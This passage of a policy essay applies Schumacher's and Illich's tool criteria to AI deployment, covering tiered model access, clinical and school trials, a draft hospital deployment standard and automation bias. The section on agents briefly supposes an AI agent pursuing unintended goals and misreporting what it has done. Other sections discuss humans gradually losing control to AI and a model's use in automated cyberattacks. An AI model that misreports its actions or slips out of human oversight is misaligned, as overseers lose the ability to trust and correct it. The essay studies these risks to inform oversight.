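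The choice of terms also affects the result. Meyers marks machine learning down for being "abstract" rather than "comprehensible", but the grid printed in Vetter's book does not include this pair. Its nearest equivalent, in the same position, is hard or easy to learn, and a chatbot would score very well on that.

Vetter's grid covers benefits in only a few pairs, such as harming or supporting health and wasting or saving time. It has no criterion for whether a technology works, which is the first of seven criteria in the technology assessment guideline from the German engineers' association VDI. This omission can favour bad products as well as penalise good ones. The Orissa stove, for example, would have done well in many cells, even though the trial found no improvement in health.

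Finally, nearly every digital device fails some cells of the matrix. Meyers observes that all smartphones count as abstract, because their workings are hidden behind a screen. She concludes that either no digital technology is convivial or the concept has to change. One change she considers is to judge digital tools by how transparent and explainable they are, an approach she takes partly from Beinsteiner's *Conviviality, the Internet, and AI* (2021). Beinsteiner doubts how far people can trace what self-learning programs produce. Meyers could then rank a simple model above a complex one, but this approach would hardly separate the clinic's two options, because a person who downloads billions of parameters can inspect every number and still not know why the model produced a particular word.

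### The defence that it is for discussion

Vetter answers most of these complaints by saying that the grid isn't meant as a measuring tool. She thinks roughly half of its terms could be quantified, but that a group would still have to argue over what the figures meant, as happens with a life-cycle assessment. She therefore suggests taking measurements first, then using the grid to organise the discussion. Meyers likewise recommends the grid for comparing technologies and finding ways to improve them.

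Some evidence suggests that the grid works in this role. Vetter reports that people who had hardly thought about technology before were soon discussing it in detail at her workshops. The grid also exposes gaps in an argument. When she applied it to claims that information technology would lead beyond capitalism, the claims usually covered one or two cells, such as who can make things, and left out the other 18, especially those on materials and infrastructure. A hospital's business case for an AI system could easily have the same fault. But these are Vetter's own impressions of a tool she invented, and nobody has compared the decisions of groups that used the grid with those of groups that did not.

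Another objection is that the grid is circular, because Vetter took its values from the kinds of projects she then assessed with it. She replies that this was deliberate. By the usual standards, the groups' bikes and toilets would look unimpressive because they add little to the economy and save little carbon, yet they matter greatly to the people who make them, and the grid helps to explain why. This is a good defence of the grid as a description of what these groups value, but it gives a hospital no reason to adopt the same values. Vetter accepts that fieldwork in another country or period might have produced other dimensions, and patients and nurses would probably rank safety and accuracy near the top.

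Researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology have used the approach without the grid. *From an ethics of deficiency to an ethics of abundance* (Weinberger, Krings and Mahr, 2025) draws on Illich and Vetter to propose five principles for technology in care: autonomy, participation, sparing use of resources, social justice and the common good. It applies them to humanoid robots, AI monitoring and modular walking frames that users can adapt. In a workshop, a developer of a monitoring system that the team had tried out for several months said users often felt watched rather than supported, and that the system did not relieve their loneliness. A person living at home with one of the walking frames described a sense of control and dignity.

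Weinberger and colleagues say that such quotations are individual views, not representative evidence. Another weakness of their comparison is that the products do different jobs. A walking frame cannot lift a patient out of bed or notice at night that someone has fallen. A care home choosing between a robot and more staff would learn from the study what to ask residents, but not which option to choose. Weinberger and colleagues acknowledge that some residents may find a robot's predictability reassuring when human care is missing or overstretched.

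### Illich's warning against mechanical use

Illich gave his own reasons for distrusting a score. In *Tools for Conviviality*, he says he does not want to contribute to an engineering manual, and he cites Plato's view that a bad statesman believes measurement can settle everything. He also writes that the criteria for recognising manipulative tools "cannot be used to exclude every tool that meets them". He cared about a society's overall balance between tools that create the demands they satisfy and tools that help people pursue their own goals.

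Meyers's argument depends on this passage. If a degrowth society could accept only convivial tools, her findings would rule out machine learning altogether. But Illich asked for a balance, so she can treat the three limits as things to improve.

Yet a few pages earlier, Illich says that his criteria should help to rule out tools and institutions that "inevitably extinguish a convivial life style". The two statements are consistent if only a few tools are so damaging that no arrangement around them would help, while the rest call for judgement. As with speed limits, he left each community to decide which tools to exclude, through temporary agreements that people would keep adjusting.

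This allows for a standard but not a pass mark. The assessment should cover the whole service, not just the product. A benefits chatbot that nobody can explain is a much smaller problem if residents can still phone an official who has the time and authority to help. A bad result in one cell is a reason to look for a remedy or an alternative before refusing the system. A formula that combined the 20 cells into one number would leave the decision to whoever chose the weights, whereas Illich wanted political control of tools in place of "decisions by experts".

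Because scoring depends so much on judgement, an organisation that already wants a system may explain away every bad result. A deployer can limit this risk by agreeing on a few grounds for refusal before it looks at any product, and by letting the people affected help choose them. For instance, a clinic might decide not to buy any system whose failure would stop it from treating patients that day.

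## Dangerous capabilities, competition and the case against limits

A clinic that agrees on its grounds for refusal in advance assumes that refusing an AI system can be the right choice. The case for applying Schumacher's and Illich's criteria to frontier AI rests on four premises:

1. A tool's structure shapes its users' freedom, whoever owns it.
2. People can foresee this effect when they decide whether to deploy the tool.
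3. Deployers are free to refuse a system or choose another.
4. The agency that a limit protects is worth the benefit that people give up.

If all four premises are true, a deployer should apply the criteria before adopting a system, and should change, restrict or refuse one that does badly on them. Critics can object to each premise, and to the criteria's preference for tools that anybody may use.

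### Ownership and foresight

Events in June 2026 suggest that control over a model can matter more than its structure. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the US Commerce Secretary ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those it employed, partly because of a suspected security flaw. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that Anthropic cut off every customer to avoid difficulties in complying. The model still worked as well as it had at release, but the people who controlled it had changed their minds about who could use it. Anthropic later restored access.

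The best reply is that the US government did not own Anthropic. A public agency or a cooperative running the same servers could have received the same order. Central hosting is part of the structure, and it let one company cut off everyone at once. Nobody could have done that to copies on customers' own machines. O'Neill and colleagues propose treating AI as a commons, which might change how its managers use this power, but they would still have it if they ran the commons from one data centre. The premise therefore needs to be qualified: structure determines how much power someone has over users, and ownership affects how they use it.

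The objection to the second premise is that nobody knows in advance what people will do with a general-purpose system. A hospital may buy a model to draft letters and discover a year later that its doctors ask it for diagnoses. But a deployer can foresee some important effects without predicting every use. For example, all of Fable 5's customers could have known that their supplier was able to withdraw it, even though none could have predicted that it would disappear on 12 June. For effects that appear only in use, such as a loss of skill, the hospital can run a trial and stop if it goes badly.

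### Open access and misuse

Illich wanted convivial tools to be open to anybody, with no certificate required. Opening a frontier model to anybody would include people who want to break into a hospital's computers. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the same ability lets a security team find and fix a flaw and lets an attacker exploit it. RUSI cites a case from late 2025 in which, by Anthropic's account, a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets.

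One answer to this problem is Anthropic's November 2026 split between Claude Fable 5.2, for all users, and Claude Mythos 5.2, for vetted organisations. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, safeguards send many questions about cybersecurity and biology to older, less capable models. By default, the company also keeps Fable users' data for 30 days to monitor safety.

These safeguards also affect harmless users. Anthropic's generally available models block most cybersecurity work, and the company says it is still trying to block fewer legitimate requests. A student teaching herself network security, or the only technician at a small charity, may find it hard to qualify for less restricted access.

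Illich's principles still allow some restriction, because he held that people may use tools only in ways that leave others equally free. His example of a tool that rarely needs a licence is a dentist's drill, which can hurt only the patient. But someone who uses a model to attack a water company can harm thousands of people who never agreed to the risk. This justifies restricting the dangerous capability, but not help with letters, homework or ordinary programming.

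The case for caution is strongest for open-weight models, because nobody can recall the copies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers also cannot make users install a fix. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that modifying the largest models takes so much expertise and hardware that the risk comes mainly from well-resourced groups. But a group that removes a model's safeguards can pass the altered copy to many others.

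Open-weight models can also come close to closed ones in sensitive areas. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b before it published the weights in August 2025, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on practical biology knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. Developers can remove some of this knowledge before release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a study in which filtering hazardous biology out of the training text made a model over ten times more resistant to relearning it than safeguards added after training did. Filtering would probably work less well for cyberattacks, because a model needs much of the same knowledge to write software well.

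A developer can publish a model's weights later but cannot take them back once they are published, so it has good reason to delay when the evidence about a dangerous capability is unclear, even though the delay disadvantages every clinic that wants its own copy. The Singapore Consensus recognises that some models might enable serious misuse if developers publish their weights, and that others might concentrate a great deal of power if developers keep them closed.

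### Who decides whom to trust

Vetting gives AI companies power that voters did not grant them. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes organisations that spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to an early version of Mythos. By June, Anthropic had given access to more than 200 companies and governments. Organisations that don't get access must defend themselves with weaker tools than their better-connected competitors have.

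The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) gives an example of how a company can misuse this position. When Anthropic released Fable 5, its safeguards also covered distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's answers. Users who triggered any other safeguard were told that an older model was answering, but those who triggered the distillation safeguard were switched to the older model without notice. Researchers protested that this held back open-source work, and within two days Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible. A restriction on distillation needs more justification than one on cyberattacks, which endanger other people directly, because distillation can also threaten the company's sales.

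Governments have reasons to make such arrangements permanent. Leicht, a writer on AI policy, says a company usually gives a risky model first to defenders, then to trusted customers and finally to everyone. In Leicht's account, a government sees that restricted access serves its interests and starts to make it standard practice. RUSI objects less to tiers of access than to how companies and governments set them, and asks who decides, by what published criteria, and how someone can appeal. It contrasts European law, which sets out officials' powers to examine models, with a US executive order of June 2026 that gives the government early access to models above a classified threshold.

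The Stimson Center would rather spend money on securing computer systems, because it expects openly available models to match Mythos within a year. But vetting users and securing systems can support each other. If attackers will have a similar model in six to nine months, vetting gives defenders that long to repair their systems. Anthropic (2026) now offers open-source projects free security scans by its strongest models, which spreads some of the benefit without opening access. It also admits that Project Glasswing, its first programme for vetted defenders, found many flaws but has not yet reduced the risk enough. The volunteers who run a scanned project get a list of flaws to fix but cannot direct the model themselves.

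*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes that developers promote access to low-risk capabilities, manage access to riskier ones and deny access to the most dangerous by default. This approach is more precise than calling a whole model open or closed. Illich's objection to certificates is a useful check on the restrictions placed on the middle group, the capabilities with managed access. A developer should be able to say which harm to other people a restriction prevents, and should lift the restriction once openly available models make it pointless.

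### Whether a deployer can afford to refuse

The third premise may fail because of competition. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect firms that keep strict human oversight to fall behind firms that hand more decisions to AI, perhaps until they can no longer compete. They expect similar pressure on states, because a country that relies on people for defence and economic planning may lose ground to one that does not. If these predictions are right, many deployers will be free to refuse only in theory.

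The competitive pressure to drop a limit depends on how much the limit costs and whether a rival can take the organisation's income. Suppose a hospital with a budget of $200 million spends $500,000 a year on a staffed enquiry desk and on practising work without AI. A rival that does neither has costs 0.25% lower, which is unlikely to put the hospital out of business. But suppose a software company spends 60% of its budget on programming, and a rival halves that cost by using AI agents. The rival's total costs are 30% lower, and customers may switch within weeks.

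Public hospitals and schools usually serve an area and receive money by a formula, so they are closer to the first case. A private hospital that competes for insurers' contracts is more exposed, as is a public hospital if the government pays every hospital the average cost of a treatment. When most hospitals cut costs with AI, that payment falls, and a hospital that kept its enquiry desk may run a deficit even if it loses no patients. Stewart's argument about appropriate technology applies here because only those who set the payments can solve this problem.

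A school that bans AI may not suffer itself, but its leavers may do worse when they compete for jobs with pupils from schools that taught them to use AI well. The opposite could also happen, because evidence on learning suggests that pupils who let AI do their work may learn less. A school therefore has to consider how a limit affects its pupils' prospects as well as its own budget.

Competition is a more serious problem for developers and states, but rivals do sometimes hold back together. OpenAI had a system for vetting cybersecurity users before Anthropic set up its formal programme, and both now restrict similar capabilities. This restraint may cost them less than it seems to, since RUSI notes that a reputation as the government's trusted partner can be commercially valuable. Developers have been less willing to slow development as a whole. In March 2023 an open letter asked them to stop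 training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, and no leading developer did.

Older agreements suggest what makes restraint last. In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause in certain experiments that combined genes from different species, and researchers apparently respected it until a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on safety rules the next year. Few laboratories could do the work, and the pause was short. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 has almost eliminated the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Manufacturers were developing substitutes, member countries restricted trade with non-members, and a fund later helped poor countries comply. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme after signing it.

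An agreement on frontier AI would have some of these advantages. Few companies can train a frontier model, and large data centres are hard to hide. But no substitute offers the same military and commercial benefits, and outsiders cannot easily see how a government uses the models it has. Kulveit and colleagues think that limits on AI's influence will serve mostly as stopgaps, because the countries that ignore them could end up with the strongest economies. They add that the more value a limit sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to evade it. This favours limits that sacrifice little, such as keeping a staffed desk open, over a general ban on a useful system.

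### What limits could cost people without doctors or tutors

The fourth premise is hardest to defend when applied to people with few alternatives. Someone with a good doctor loses little by refusing medical AI, but someone a day's journey from a doctor may lose the only medical advice available. A modest local model might also be the kind of second-rate technology that Emmanuel warned against.

The best test in medicine is a trial in 16 Kenyan clinics, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). In these clinics, clinical officers with a three-year diploma do much of the work of doctors. The researchers randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without an AI system that read their notes during the consultation and suggested corrections, which the officers could ignore. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between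 April and July 2025, and experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

| Measure | With AI | Without AI | Adjusted comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 2.2% (102 of 4,693) | 2.0% (94 of 4,654) | Odds 23% lower with AI; range from 45% lower to 8% higher |
| Death or hospital admission | 14 patients | 17 patients | No significant difference |
| Average spending on antibiotics | $3.71 | $3.85 | $0.15 lower with AI |

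The adjustment reverses the direction of the main result because the two groups of officers saw different proportions of their patients at each clinic. The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI, but anything from 13 fewer to one more is plausible, so the model may have prevented none. Officers with AI were clearly better at recording an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. The model cost four cents per patient, so if the best estimate is right, preventing one failure cost about $8 in model fees.

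The trial also shows a drawback of user control. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the system's most serious warnings and considered 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. The officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases, and the experts considered the officers' actions unjustified in 72%. The officers' freedom to overrule the system may therefore have reduced its benefit. But about 4% of the warnings contained unsafe or inappropriate advice, which officers would also have followed if they had been required to obey the system.

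Trials in schools have found larger effects. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. Researchers asked teachers in the AI group to use Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks. The pupils' results improved by 0.26 standard deviations (*p* = 0.029), enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) says that the trial covered 12 schools in one district and had the education ministry's support. Google was testing its own product, although it registered its plan in advance.

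*From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, by De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, reports a gain of 0.31 standard deviations among pupils in Nigeria after six weeks of after-school English tutoring with a Microsoft product based on GPT-4. The extra study time may explain part of the gain.

These results weaken any argument for keeping AI out of poor clinics and schools. They do not show that poor users need a frontier model, because none of the trials compared a strong model with a weaker one. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the best open-weight models have since overtaken it. A local model could therefore probably produce gains like those in Nigeria if the school had electricity and suitable computers. The difference between strong and weak models may matter more for a rare disease or a complicated legal case, where a weaker model is more likely to be wrong.

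Dependence is also riskier for people with few alternatives. *IyàwóBench* (2026), a test of AI advice on fevers in Nigerian clinics, notes that Babylon Health's service in Rwanda ended in 2023 after the company collapsed. It also cites an evaluation in 16 Kenyan clinics in which 7.8% of an AI system's recommendations were actively harmful. A health ministry could use a hosted frontier model and still respond to both risks by continuing to train clinical officers and keeping a local model ready in case the hosted one becomes unavailable.

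Refusing a technology can also protect professionals more than the people they serve. Illich complained that as medical tools became simpler, doctors insisted more strongly on being the only ones to use them. If a medical association opposes AI advice where there are no doctors, it may be defending its members' position more than patients' control over their own care. The premise is therefore plausible when a limit preserves an alternative and people lose little by it, but much less plausible when the limit leaves people with no help at all. In that case, those people should have the main say over the limit.

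### Systems that do more than wait for a user

Schumacher and Illich wrote about tools that do nothing unless somebody uses them. But an AI agent can keep working after its user has left, and it may pursue a goal that neither its developer nor its user intended. The criteria would not test for this. A cheap agent that runs on a clinic's own server and is easy to switch off could do well on price, scale and dependence while misreporting what it has done, so a deployer needs separate evidence that such a system is safe.

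The criteria also judge one deployment at a time, while Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with the combined effect of millions. They start from the observation that economies, cultures and states mostly serve human interests. People keep them that way partly through deliberate choices, such as how to vote and what to buy. But these systems also need people to work, pay taxes, spread ideas and serve in armies. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour. A government that needs its citizens' work has a reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content.

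If AI takes over most of this work, that reason weakens, and people also have less money and less power to press their demands by striking or refusing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to one that lives on oil revenue and can neglect its citizens. The changes reinforce one another, since companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to influence laws and public opinion. This can happen without any AI system seeking power. The result could be a permanent loss of human influence, and possibly human extinction.

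*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this scenario and a similar one, points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. It is also uncertain whether people would lose power if they were less needed. Pensioners do little paid work but have much political influence. Norway has remained democratic despite its oil, probably because its institutions were strong before the oil was found. But most pensioners once worked, and Norway still needs its people for nearly everything else, so neither example shows what would happen if hardly anyone's work were needed.

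Illich's idea of radical monopoly comes closest to this argument, because it describes a whole society losing the ability to do without something. Kulveit and colleagues leave open how to recognise the point where human influence becomes critically weak, and Illich's idea could help with this. They suggest national measures, such as AI's share of the economy and the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes. A single organisation can use measures drawn from the criteria, such as how many days it could work without AI and whether an affected person can still reach an official with the power to change a decision.

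A government could add these up. If nine in ten hospitals in a region could not admit patients for a week without AI, the region would have a problem even if each hospital's choice had been reasonable. The figures would also show what Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment, in which employers stop training people because they expect AI to do the work. A hospital with experienced nurses but no trainees may look safe today but be unable to manage without AI in ten years.

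Such measures would help people notice a loss of control while they could still reverse it, but would not restore the bargaining power that comes from being needed. A hospital that keeps 20 people trained to work without AI can keep running if its AI supplier fails. But if it no longer employs 500 other workers, they have still lost their wages and their ability to strike. Kulveit and colleagues warn that even public payments to such people could leave them dependent on a government that no longer needs their taxes.

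## A deployment standard built from the criteria

To learn how many days it could work without AI, a hospital has to switch the system off, and it has to decide beforehand what it will do if it can manage only half a day. The standard below is meant to set both the test and the response in advance. It is new, based on Schumacher's and Illich's criteria and the evidence on how they fared, and no organisation has adopted or tested it. Its pass levels are starting points for discussion, since no study shows that a threshold of 80% is better than one of 75%.

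### The draft standard

The deployer first writes one page that names the task, the place, the people affected and how they manage now. The page also gives evidence that the system is safe and does the task at least as well as the current arrangement. A system that fails this step needs no further tests. The evidence is needed because Vetter's grid doesn't cover whether a technology works. Comparing the system with the current arrangement avoids the mistake made by promoters of the wheeled toolcarrier, who compared it with a tractor that farmers were never going to buy.

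| | Control | Scale | Dependency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Can staff overrule the system, and can affected people refuse it without losing out? | Does the whole service improve once the deployer counts all the extra work? | Could the organisation work without the system, or replace it? |
| Evidence | 200 planted errors a year; waiting times for people who ask for a person instead | Total staff hours, cost and jobs, before and after, at the full price | A 48-hour trial without the system; unaided skill checks twice a year; a costed move to another supplier |
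| Pass level | Staff catch at least 80% of planted errors; people who refuse wait at most 10% longer | After a year, fewer hours and less money per person helped, or a better result that the deployer named in advance | Staff complete all urgent work; unaided skill stays within an agreed margin; exit takes 90 days and 0.5% of the yearly budget at most |
| Who judges | A panel of front-line staff and affected people, with affected people in the majority | An auditor from outside the department that bought the system | The head of the service and an outside examiner |
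| After a fail | The system may make suggestions but not act on them; a second fail ends its use for that task | The deployer stops expanding and cuts back to the tasks where it helps | The deployer pays for a fallback before going on, or refuses the system if urgent work stopped |

Planted errors are mistakes that an examiner adds to the system's output, such as an urgent patient marked as routine, to see whether staff notice. The examiner corrects any that staff miss before anyone is harmed. Airports already test baggage screeners this way, with software that adds images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags.

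Only the examiner and a few senior managers know the date of the 48-hour trial, and they can switch the system back on if anyone is in danger. The skill checks need a baseline from before the launch and a comparison group that keeps working without the system. The Polish colonoscopy study showed that a fall in performance is hard to interpret without such a group.

Permission to use the system lapses after a year unless the judges renew it, whereas most organisations keep a system until somebody makes the case for removing it. The deployer also sets aside money for the exit cost, since the judges can hardly order a withdrawal that the organisation can't afford.

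### What existing and proposed rules cover

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank emergency patients, mark exams or help to decide claims for public benefits. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties on human oversight, deployers and rights assessments to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Public authorities' older systems have until 2 August 2030, so a public hospital has some reason to buy early.

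*Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard or reverse an output and stop the system. *Article 26* requires deployers to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Deployers must also suspend a system that appears dangerous, and tell workers and the people affected by its decisions that it is in use. But telling a patient about a system does not give her the right to refuse it. European data protection law goes further for decisions that a machine makes alone, which people can usually contest and have a person review, but these rights generally do not apply when an official makes the final decision.

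*Article 27* comes closest to the draft standard's opening page. Before first use, a public body must describe how and how often it will use the system, whom it may harm, who will oversee it and how people can complain. Private providers of public services have the same duty, and the European Commission's *Recital 96* includes healthcare among those services. The deployer must send the result to a regulator, but there is no pass level, and a deployer that describes a serious risk may still go ahead. *Article 27* also leaves out AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a regulated product. A hospital would therefore have to assess a system that ranks emergency patients, but perhaps not a system that reads scans. An agent that only drafts letters is probably not high-risk.

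Another European law, the Data Act, covers leaving a supplier. From 12 January 2027, cloud companies may no longer charge a customer for moving data to a competitor or to the customer's own machines. *EU cloud switching fees end in January* (Nordqvist, 2026) says customers will still pay for engineers to reconnect and test programs, for two suppliers at once during the move, and for replacements for any features the new service lacks. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), suppliers can also charge penalties for ending a contract early if they disclosed them beforehand.

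A hosted AI system probably counts as a cloud service under the Data Act, but the supplier doesn't have to hand over the model. A hospital that switches suppliers can therefore take its records but not the model its staff have learned to work with. To prepare a costed plan for switching, a deployer could adapt the 28-question contract checklist in the Dutch regulator's draft guidance, which Rijo (2026) describes in *Cloud providers lose switching fees in January 2027, ACM guidance says*.

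Developers' safety frameworks, like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, tie the release of a model to tests for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. These tests benefit deployers but don't measure exit costs or lost skills. A framework may even make it more likely that a deployer suddenly loses access to a model, because a developer that takes safety seriously has to be willing to withdraw a model quickly.

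Britain has proposed an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, for its presidency of the G20 in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts should check developers, and AI should be used for good ends and kept from bad actors. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that the government wants this agreement before it legislates at home. The compact is still an outline, and its guardrails deal mainly with developers.

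| What the draft standard asks for | AI Act (high-risk systems) | Data Act | Developers' frameworks | Manchester Compact (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff can overrule or stop the system | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Proof that staff catch errors | No | No | No | No |
| Affected people can refuse without loss | No, but deployers must inform them | No | No | No |
| A count of total cost and workload | No | No | No | No |
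| An affordable move to another supplier | No | Partly | No | No |
| Urgent work can go on without AI | No | No | No | No |
| Checks on unaided skill | No | No | No | No |
| A review date with power to withdraw | Partly: suspension if dangerous | No, but customers may leave | Partly: the developer may withdraw | No |

Control is the best covered of the three criteria, though mostly from the perspective of the person operating the system. Nobody has to show that the service as a whole improved, or that it could continue if every AI supplier failed.

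Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks to write and test exit plans for outside computer services that support their critical functions. A health ministry could copy that rule without waiting for an AI law.

### Decisions that already resemble the standard

Utah's pilot of AI prescribing for acne has two of the draft standard's features. The AI can choose from only a narrow range of treatments, which limits the harm a mistake can do, and physicians check less as evidence accumulates. But even if physicians find no serious errors among the first 100 patients, the true rate could be as high as 3%, by a rule of thumb that divides three by the number of cases. After 500 cases without a serious error, the upper limit is 0.6%. That may be low enough for a skin cream but would be too high for a blood thinner, so another state that copied the stages for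 riskier drugs would need far more patients in each.

The 2026 bans in New York and Los Angeles take the opposite approach by refusing AI first. Calling the Los Angeles measure a moratorium implies that the district will decide again later. To learn something in the meantime, it would have to test pupils' unaided writing and mathematics now, set a date for the decision, and name the results that would lead it to lift, keep or narrow the ban. It would also need a comparison, which it could get by letting a few randomly chosen schools use AI for explanations and practice while the ban continues in the rest.

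Old Order Amish communities in the United States have more practice at this than any school district. In *What Technology Wants* (2010), Kevin Kelly writes that a member who likes gadgets typically asks the bishop for permission to try a new device, and the bishop agrees on condition that the member will give it up if the community finds that it harms him or others. His neighbours then watch how it affects his family and work, sometimes for years. Each congregation of a few dozen families decides for itself, so one may allow a device that another forbids.

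The congregation often sets conditions instead of banning a technology. In *The Riddle of Amish Culture*, the sociologist Donald Kraybill describes how Amish churches in Pennsylvania gave up home telephones early in the twentieth century but later let families share one in an outdoor hut. People could then call a vet without letting calls interrupt dinner or replace visits. When dairies began to insist on refrigerated milk tanks in the late 1960s, the bishops bargained over the terms before accepting them. Farmers cooled the milk with diesel engines instead of mains electricity, and the dairies agreed not to collect it on Sundays. A single clinic will not win much from an AI company, just as a single farmer could hardly have won that concession from the dairies.

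Withdrawal can be painful even with this much preparation. In 1966 about a hundred families left the Old Order churches around Lancaster, Pennsylvania, largely over farm machines and other equipment that the bishops wanted members to give up. The power to refuse a technology also belongs to the congregation more than to the member, since a baptised man who keeps a forbidden car risks expulsion and shunning. A hospital can adopt the trial period and the conditions, but it has to write down what counts as harm because it lacks the shared religion that helps Amish neighbours agree on this.

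### A hospital group works through it

All the figures in this example are invented. A regional hospital group with a yearly budget of $400 million receives 200,000 referrals a year from family doctors. Staff spend 30 minutes on each referral, reading it, deciding how urgent it is, booking an appointment and writing to the patient. An hour of staff time costs $40, and each staff member works 1,600 hours a year.

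The group could pay a supplier for a frontier agent that does most of this, run an open-weight model on its own servers, or go on as before. Either AI system would cost $800,000 a year before staff time. Staff would check every decision and catch 80% of the system's serious errors, which are those that put an urgent patient in the routine queue.

| | Hosted frontier agent | Open-weight model on own servers | No AI |
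|---|---|---|---|
| Staff time per referral, with checking | 12 minutes | 15 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Full-time staff | 25 | 31 | 63 |
| Total yearly cost | $2.4 million | $2.8 million | $4.0 million |
| Serious errors before checking | 800 | 1,600 | – |
| Serious errors that reach patients | 160 | 320 | 240 |
| Share of referrals staff could handle unaided | 40% | 50% | 100% |
| Exit cost after a sudden loss or fault | $2.28 million | $0.5 million | None |

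Both AI systems pass the scale criterion because they save money and staff time. Referrals would have to rise to 500,000 a year before staff using the hosted agent spent as many hours as they do now. The group would also lose about 38 posts. The standard requires it to publish that number but sets no limit on it, and Schumacher would have objected to the lack of a limit.

The 48-hour trial should go well with either system if no more than a fifth of referrals are urgent and staff can identify those quickly. The hosted agent fails on exit cost, which is about $2.28 million against the group's limit of $2 million. This estimate assumes that the agent disappears overnight, as Claude Fable 5 did in June 2026. Connecting and testing a replacement and retraining staff would take 90 days and cost $1.1 million. During that time, the remaining 25 staff could handle only 40% of referrals by hand, and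 temporary staff at $80 an hour would handle the rest for about $1.18 million.

A contract that guaranteed 90 days' notice would cut the exit cost to about $1.3 million, including three months' fees to the old supplier during the move. But a contract cannot stop a government from ordering the supplier to cut customers off, so the group has to plan for a sudden cutoff.

The control and dependency criteria therefore conflict with the first requirement, that the system do the job at least as well as people do now. The open-weight model would leave the group in charge of its own equipment, but it would send 80 more patients a year to the wrong queue than using no AI. The hosted agent would protect 80 patients a year but leave the group dependent on its supplier. Adding up points would hide this choice, and a group that cared only about independence would wrongly choose the open-weight model.

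The group's best option is to keep an open-weight model ready on rented servers as a fallback, for $300,000 a year, and use the hosted agent from day to day. The total cost would be $2.7 million. If the agent became unavailable, staff would need 15 minutes per referral instead of 30, and the exit cost would fall to about $1.3 million, low enough to pass. The fallback would let through about 40 more serious errors over the 90 days than the agent would have, which is a reason to finish the move quickly.

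Letting patients choose a person over the agent would add little cost. If 5% did so, staff would spend another 3,000 hours a year, or $120,000, handling their 10,000 referrals. This work would also keep the staff in practice.

This whole result depends on how many errors the staff catch. The number of serious errors that reach patients is:

*referrals × the system's error rate × (1 − share that staff catch)*

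If staff catch 60% of the agent's errors instead of 80%, 320 reach patients, and the group would do better with no AI. The two options are equal at 70%. That threshold is also why the standard asks for 200 planted errors a year. If staff caught 40 out of 50, their true rate could plausibly be from 67% to 89%, so the group could not tell whether it was above 70%. If they caught 160 out of 200, the range would be 74% to 85%, and the group could renew the agent's permission with some confidence.

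### Whether human reviewers catch AI errors

An 80% catch rate may be optimistic. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated 20% correctly and the most experienced 45%. If the hospital group's staff caught only 45% of serious errors, 440 a year would reach its patients.

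Explanations do not seem to solve the problem. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American clinicians short descriptions of patients with breathing failure and asked for a diagnosis. A deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from a baseline of 73%. When the model also showed which parts of the X-ray it had relied on, their accuracy was still 9.1 points below the baseline, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

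Reviewers can do better when they have information that the machine lacks. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare workers received some wrong risk scores for families because of a fault in the scoring tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that the workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. They could read the families' records and had heard what the callers reported. Reviewers can also reject correct output, as the clinical officers in Kenya did when they ignored most of the valid warnings they received.

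Staff also need time, and managers who will support them. From 2014, Polish job centres used a computer program to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different kinds of help. Clerks formally made every decision and could change the program's result. But according to the campaign group Panoptykon, they did so in only 0.58% of cases, and often accepted the result because they were short of time or feared having to justify themselves.

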